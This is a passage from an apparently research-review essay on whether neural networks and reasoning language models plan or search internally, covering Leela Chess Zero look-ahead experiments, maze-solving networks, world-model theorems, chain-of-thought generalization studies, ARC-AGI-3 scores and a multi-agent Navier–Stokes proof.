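The most-studied version of Leela Chess Zero's policy network passes each position through 15 layers with no loops, so it's the kind of network Millidge had in mind. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this network considers future moves. Each square of the board has its own activations in every layer, so they could find where the network stored information about a future move.

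They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In a typical puzzle, the player gives up a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player then makes a decisive move. The researchers changed each board slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the network rated the original first move much lower. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed board into the network's computation for the original one.

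Replacing the layer 10 activations on the square where the follow-up would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of 0.55. A probe could also predict the follow-up move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

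Jenner and colleagues identified part of the route this information takes. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often links the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Setting that link to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing this link had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

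These experiments show that a future move influences the present one, but not that the network compares different lines of play. The researchers also selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so we can't infer from the results how often the network relies on it in ordinary games.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though these signs weakened with distance. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network was split between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of a follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network were comparing the two lines, though Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

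Cruz leaves testing on chess with modified rules to future work. The test would be valuable, but even a network that searches might fail it. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that specialize in the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, so the network's knowledge of these moves is in its weights. If someone changed how rooks move, an internal search would keep using the old rules unless the network had learned to take the rules as an input. AlphaZero's search is external, so a programmer can give it the new rules directly.

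### When a habit overrides the calculation

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move and a later one replaced it. Using criteria similar to Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

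The signs of look-ahead were present in the forgotten puzzles too. In 87.3% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety was overriding the calculation. When they adjusted the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it found the right first move in many more puzzles and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten ones.

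They also ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. But the positions probably never occurred in training. The network seems to have applied a learned pattern that was sensible in its training games to positions where the pattern was wrong.

This is the closest the Leela studies come to an off-distribution test. The shift is mild, since the puzzles still use the ordinary rules and starting position. The habit is also useful overall, because the last layer raised the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268. Still, a wrong move on an unfamiliar board is weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead. External search eventually corrected these mistakes, but the last layer's bad move preferences made the search need more computation, much as AlphaZero's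 outdated estimates slowed its search in the altered mazes.

### Networks that solve larger mazes

Networks with loops can sometimes solve much larger problems than those in their training data. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on 9-by-9 mazes. It solved 59-by-59 and even 201-by-201 mazes without retraining when they ran it for more rounds.

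Earlier networks of this kind got worse when they ran for too long, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. To solve this, they gave the network a copy of the original maze in every round, so that information about it couldn't be lost along the way.

This is strong behavioral evidence of generalization to larger mazes. But a network can solve a maze without searching for a route. In dead-end filling, for example, the solver blocks every dead end except the start and finish, then blocks any new dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. The rule uses only the squares around each position, so it works on mazes of any size if it runs long enough. It never proposes or compares routes.

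*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson et al., 2024) presents evidence that a maze-solving network had learned a variant of dead-end filling. The experiments varied the size of the mazes, whether they contained loops, and whether the start was at a dead end. The network failed when the start wasn't at a dead end. Correct dead-end filling would handle such a start, so the network had learned a rule that depended on a feature of its training mazes. A test that changed only the size would have missed this.

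### What a successful policy must encode

These experiments examine particular networks. Two theorems ask what any policy must contain if it copes well with a wide enough range of situations.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a set of variables, each with probabilities that depend on its direct causes. A shift is an intervention on some of these variables, such as fixing one at a particular value, or a random mixture of interventions with known probabilities. The policy's input specifies which shift applies. The policy's regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own.

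The theorem assumes that the payoff function is known, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables on which its payoff depends, and that the best decision varies across shifts. For almost all environments that meet these conditions, an observer who knows the optimal decisions under all the shifts can work out which of the variables that affect the payoff cause which others, and with what probabilities. If the policy has a small regret, the observer can recover an approximate model, whose error grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

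The mouse from *Discovering Agents* shows how this works, if we remove the ice so that it always goes where it chooses. The cheese is normally on the right with probability $q = 0.9$, which the observer doesn't know. An experimenter announces that with probability $m$ she will put the cheese on the left, and otherwise leave it where it would normally be. The cheese is then on the right with probability $(1-m)q$, so an optimal mouse goes right as long as this is above one half. The observer raises $m$ until the mouse switches to the left, at $m^{\star} = 4/9$, and calculates

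$$q = \frac{1}{2(1-m^{\star})} = 0.9.$$

If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.05, it can switch slightly too early or too late, so the observer's estimate will be between about 0.86 and 0.95. The full proof uses many such switching points to recover the other probabilities and the causal links.

The second theorem covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fully visible environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out a Sokoban level, where some pushes are irreversible. The agent receives a goal with up to $n$ stages, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

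Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that for $n > 1$, an observer can use the agent's policy to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve trying the action many times, but the first requires the outcome to occur at most $k$ times and the second more than $k$ times. The agent's first move reveals which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier one, so its choice switches when $k$ is close to the expected number of occurrences. If $P$ is 0.7, for example, the switch for 100 tries should come when $k$ is around 70.

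Longer goals allow more accurate estimates of the transition probabilities. With $P = 0.7$ and no avoidable failures, the maximum error is about 0.22 for goals with 10 stages and 0.07 for goals with 100. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent good only at one-stage goals need not encode the transition probabilities at all.

So a policy that doesn't encode an accurate model, such as a list of habits that worked in training, must do badly on some of these goals or shifts. But the theorems apply to agents that succeed across the whole range, and the chess and Go networks fall far short of that on unfamiliar positions, so their success in a few new situations doesn't imply that they have a complete model.

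### A model without a search

Even a policy that meets the theorems' conditions need not search. The theorems show that an observer can calculate a model from the policy's choices, but not that the policy uses a model to choose. The mouse could store the rule "go right if $m$ is below 4/9". Training could have found this threshold by trial and error. The observer could still recover the 0.9 from the rule, although the mouse never forecasts where the cheese will be.

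Storing every answer separately becomes implausible as the number of situations grows. With 20 variables that an experimenter can each turn on, turn off or leave alone, there are about 3.5 billion interventions. A network that handled them all well would probably need a compact way to compute its answers.

That computation still might not be a search. A successor representation adapts to new rewards without tracing a path, and dead-end filling solves mazes without comparing routes. To show that a network uses its model to search, researchers need to find the alternatives it considers and the process that chooses between them, then show that changing either one changes the network's behavior. The Sokoban studies come closest to showing this.

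## What happens when reasoning language models meet unfamiliar problems?

Researchers needed probes to find the Sokoban network's plans in its activations, but a reasoning language model does much of its work in plain text. Before answering, it writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which it may try one approach, find that the approach fails and try another. This looks like runtime search, but the model's way of searching is itself an amortized policy, because the neural network that chooses each word learned in training which words tend to lead to right answers.

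AlphaZero learned its network, but programmers wrote its search procedure. Its PUCT rule therefore works the same way on an unfamiliar board as on a familiar one, even when the network's estimates are bad. A reasoning model has to learn how to search as well. On an unfamiliar problem, it can propose bad ideas or misjudge them, as AlphaZero can, but it can also search badly, for example by giving up early or repeating an approach that has already failed. So failure on a new problem is weak evidence that the model doesn't search on familiar ones. Success doesn't show that the model searched either, because its chain of thought may be a routine like long multiplication, which takes many steps but never compares alternatives.

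### Four ways to spend computation at runtime

The simplest method is a single long chain. If $x$ is the problem, $z$ the chain and $y$ the answer, the model first samples $z$ from $p(z \mid x)$ and then $y$ from $p(y \mid x, z)$, using the same weights for both. A longer chain gives the model more passes through the network and so more room to search. Many developers let users set the reasoning effort, which roughly controls the chain's length.

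A second method is to sample many separate answers and select one. ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI systems on puzzles meant to be new to them, did this with a 2024 OpenAI model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a run with 6 samples per task and a larger one with 1,024, which used 172 times as much computation.

External tree search is closer to AlphaZero. A separate program stores the tree and selects which branch to extend, while the language model generates and evaluates possible next steps.

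The last method changes the model's weights. When AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, meets a hard problem, it can generate many variants of the problem and train on them before trying the original again. Researchers call this test-time training. TTT-Discover, developed by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in 2026, also uses it. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how TTT-Discover sped up graphics-chip code used in AlphaFold, beating the best human version by over 15%. The engineers who had set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed.

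Test-time training breaks the rule that testers should freeze a system's weights as soon as the situation changes. It also makes the relocated consequentialism thesis harder to state. The weights change in response to results, as in ordinary training, but after deployment and to solve a single problem. A defender of the thesis could call this training and an opponent could call it runtime search, and both would be accurate.

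### What a checker adds

Sampling many answers helps only if something can tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a perfect checker recognizes a right answer whenever it sees one. The chance of success with $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each sample has a probability $p$ of 1% of being correct, 100 samples will include a correct answer 63% of the time, and 1,000 almost always will. If an unfamiliar problem lowers $p$ to 0.01%, 1,000 samples will include one only about 10% of the time. If the model never proposes the right answer, no number of samples will help. The learned policy therefore limits what search by repeated sampling can find.

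Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also accepts wrong ones with probability $q$. The first answer it accepts is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 50% of the answers it accepts are right when the policy is right 1% of the time, but only about 1% are when the policy is right 0.01% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't improve these percentages. An exact checker never accepts a wrong answer, however rare the right ones are. Exact checking is therefore most valuable on unfamiliar problems, where the policy is usually wrong.

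A good checker gives the system information its policy lacks. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whether or not the proof resembles anything in the model's training data. If the model grades its own answers, whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to accept it, much as KataGo's value network repeated one error throughout the search tree.

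Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows several pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and asks for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. The example pairs let a program partly check a solution. It can have a model guess the rule, test the guess on the pairs and return any errors for another attempt. ARC Prize (2025) featured such "refinement loops" prominently in its review of that year. According to figures reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the best loop, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 54% of ARC-AGI-2 at $30 per puzzle, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20. The loop probably helped, but the system using it also had a different model and spent nearly 14 times as much per puzzle.

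### Chains of thought outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models had to transform strings of letters in two steps. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models wrote out the intermediate string before the answer, as a short chain of thought.

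Zhao and colleagues found that models got the whole chain right every time when the test used the same combinations of operations as training. When the models were trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which was to move a letter twice, accuracy fell to 0.01%. It was zero when one or both of the operations were missing from the training data.

The errors are more informative than the scores. On the fourth combination, the models almost always got the final answer wrong, even though they always got the intermediate string right. In training, moving a letter had always been followed by replacing letters, so a model that had learned this sequence would turn APPLE into PPLEA and then into CCYRN, when the right answer was PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues trained other models only on replacing letters and then moving one, and asked them to do the steps in reverse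 order. Their final answers were always right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but their intermediate strings were always wrong, evidently because they had followed the order they knew.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. In their experiments, the chain was clearly a stored routine, but the task gave the models little reason to learn anything else. The training data included only three combinations of operations, which is very little evidence that any operation can follow any other, and the rule "after moving a letter, replace the letters" fit that data perfectly. The task also did not require search, because each problem had one prescribed series of steps. The models quickly learned a new combination when fine-tuned on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples used it, which suggests that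 they already had most of what they needed.

The paper also includes a theorem, which supports the conclusion less than it appears to. If errors cost at most $B$, and $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ measures how far the test distribution is from the training one, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta_{\text{TV}} + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}.$$

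$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected cost on the test and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in training. Since the cost can never exceed $B$, the bound gives no information once $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ reaches one half. For a combination that never occurs in training, $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ is 1, so the theorem is compatible with both total failure and perfect generalization.

### Longer puzzles

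In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested commercial reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or travelers. They compared models that write a long chain of thought with counterparts that don't. On small puzzles, the counterparts did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both, although this happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models.

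The gain from reasoning rose and then vanished as the puzzles grew, so $\Delta$ would be positive from small to medium puzzles and negative from medium to large ones. One of the pairs also fails the requirement to keep the weights the same, because DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are separately trained versions of a model. The other pair is a single model with its thinking switched on or off.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the collapse doesn't reveal a fundamental limit on reasoning. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and the models recognized their output limits. Solution length is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks one at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, $N$ disks take at least $2^N - 1$ moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves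 and 15 take 32,767, yet a few lines of code can generate all of them. The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out.

These objections greatly weaken the evidence from the largest puzzles. They matter less for the medium ones, where the reasoning models solved problems that their non-reasoning counterparts couldn't. But a planner and a stored rule can both fail when puzzles get larger, and nobody controlled which puzzles the models had seen in training.

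### Internal and external search in board games

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the comparison required for the test. The DeepMind team trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer only on text records of chess, Chess960 and two other games. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write out the position that follows a move. An external tree search can therefore run on the model's predictions alone, without a program that encodes the rules.

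The model used the same weights with and without search, and its gains from search were:

| Simulations per move | Elo gain in chess | Elo gain in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 99 |
| 250 | 175 | 154 |
| 500 | 225 | 228 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 283 |
| 2,000 | 340 | 324 |

Search helped about equally in both games, so $\Delta$ is close to zero. This doesn't count against the prediction that search helps more on unfamiliar positions, because the DeepMind model was trained on Chess960. The searchless network from Ruoss and colleagues played in the same tournaments. Its rating was within 3 points of the DeepMind model's in ordinary chess but 70 points behind in Chess960, and Schultz and colleagues suggest that their model's training on Chess960 may explain the larger gap. Retraining their model without the Chess960 games and repeating the measurements would show whether search helps more when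 Chess960 is unfamiliar.

In a test of how well it knows the rules, the model was given randomly generated boards that never arise in normal play. It chose a legal move 99.6% of the time and predicted the next position correctly equally often. The test didn't measure how good the moves were.

Schultz and colleagues also taught the model to search without an outside program. They wrote out small search trees as text, up to three moves deep, and fine-tuned the model to produce such trees. In one example, the model initially ranked a move to d6 highest. After searching its three top-ranked moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Larger trees improved its play. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

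This internal search is a form of search, since the model writes out alternatives, evaluates their results and chooses between them. It is also an amortized policy, because the model learned to write search trees by copying examples. A learned policy can therefore consist of searching, and an off-distribution test then measures how well the learned search works on unfamiliar problems. The results for internal search are for ordinary chess, so they don't show how well it generalizes.

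### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of novelty than the grid puzzles. Its turn-based games have no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models scored below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

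A model can do well on the grid puzzles and still do badly in the games. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest comparison of scores with and without extended reasoning. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort and in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

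| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, the maximum setting scored 27.5 percentage points higher than no extended reasoning, although a little reasoning was worse than none. In the other setup, the gain was 1.9 points, but there was hardly any room above 96.7%. The setup made more difference than the effort level. Switching from notes only to the other setup added 61.5 points even with no extended reasoning.

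The same change helped an earlier model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. A model that has lost its reasons for earlier actions has to work out the game again on each turn. The low scores were therefore partly due to missing information, which testers could easily have mistaken for an inability to plan.

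The setting with no extended reasoning isn't equivalent to raw network play, either. The model still writes notes and acts over many turns, so it can record what an action did and use that record later. It may also plan within a single pass through the network, as the Sokoban and chess networks seem to.

Astra's notes are better evidence of planning than its scores. For each game, the model invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what the controls did, and which changes to make in what order. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Trying things at random would have taken many more actions, so the low count suggests that the model often worked out what an action would do before taking it.

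In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra wrote programs to find routes through the maze, to handle combat and the patrols, and to compare its predictions with what happened. It had learned how to write such programs in training, but the programs searched for good moves in this particular game at runtime, using rules Astra had discovered while playing. The trained system was clearly doing consequentialist reasoning here, and it had written much of the code for that reasoning itself.

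It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize keeps the test games semi-private, but anyone can play the 25 public ones, and developers may have trained on them or on similar games. As ARC Prize points out, the games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't cover the novelty that arises in open-ended work.

### A proof and a failed invention

Research problems seem more novel, since nobody has solved them. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running copies of an internal model, reached the proof in 88 hours. They sent one another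 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

This was plainly search on a huge scale. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and passed the most useful findings from one group to another. The agents had not learned the proof in training, but they had earlier work to build on. About 100 of them had already solved a related problem on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave the agents working on it the Euler solution. They could also run code and read a saved copy of the internet.

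The agents also had human ideas to draw on. Quanta Magazine reports that the work relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, very different from most people's approach. A promising route to the new theorem was therefore already in the literature. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the weights changed during the search.

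A month later, the research group Epoch AI published a much less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), two models tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task either.

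The mathematics and AI research results differ in almost everything that could matter, including the model, the amount of computation, and how much earlier work pointed towards the answer, so they don't show that search succeeds in one field and fails in the other. How easily answers can be checked doesn't obviously explain the contrast. A new training method can be tested by running it, and Lean didn't guide the 88-hour search for the proof in the way that it guides AlphaProof's search. OpenAI's agents found the proof first, and GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it.

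Fable 5 did far better on another task in AI research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the record. None of the models tested found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked resembled published ones. Long experimentation at runtime evidently helps when the task is to combine and adjust known ideas. The 2% result suggests that experimentation helped the same model much less when the key idea was missing, although the two percentages measure different things.

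Poor search may also be part of the problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that worked on unpublished research questions and didn't backtrack effectively when an approach was failing. Extra time helps little if an agent uses it to continue with a bad plan.

### Separating search from learned skill

Testers would need to vary the search and the model's prior knowledge independently to separate their effects. They could collect research problems that people solved after the model's training ended, as Epoch AI did with its training method, and pair each with a problem of similar difficulty whose key idea was in the training data. The same frozen model would attempt both kinds with and without search. Testers would again measure $\Delta$, the gain from search on problems with an unseen key idea minus the gain on the others.

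The condition without search should get the same amount of computation as the condition with it. Otherwise, 10,000 agents might beat one simply because they make 10,000 attempts. Testers could have one set of agents work independently, each making a single attempt without revising it, and have another set share findings and abandon failing approaches. Both sets would get the same total number of tokens, the same library and the same checker. If the coordinated agents did no better, the success would come from sampling a good policy many times, and the formula for $n$ samples would predict it.

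Experiments should also control for the information a system has. Epoch AI ran a similar test with a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, by giving agents detailed information and all the strategic advice an experienced player could think of. Three mid-2026 models completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, but remained well below an expert's score of about 20, so a lack of advice was only a small part of their difficulty. The equivalent experiment for the Navier–Stokes problem would instead remove the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa from both the training data and the saved internet. If 10,000 agents still found a proof, they would have had to find the missing strategy by searching.
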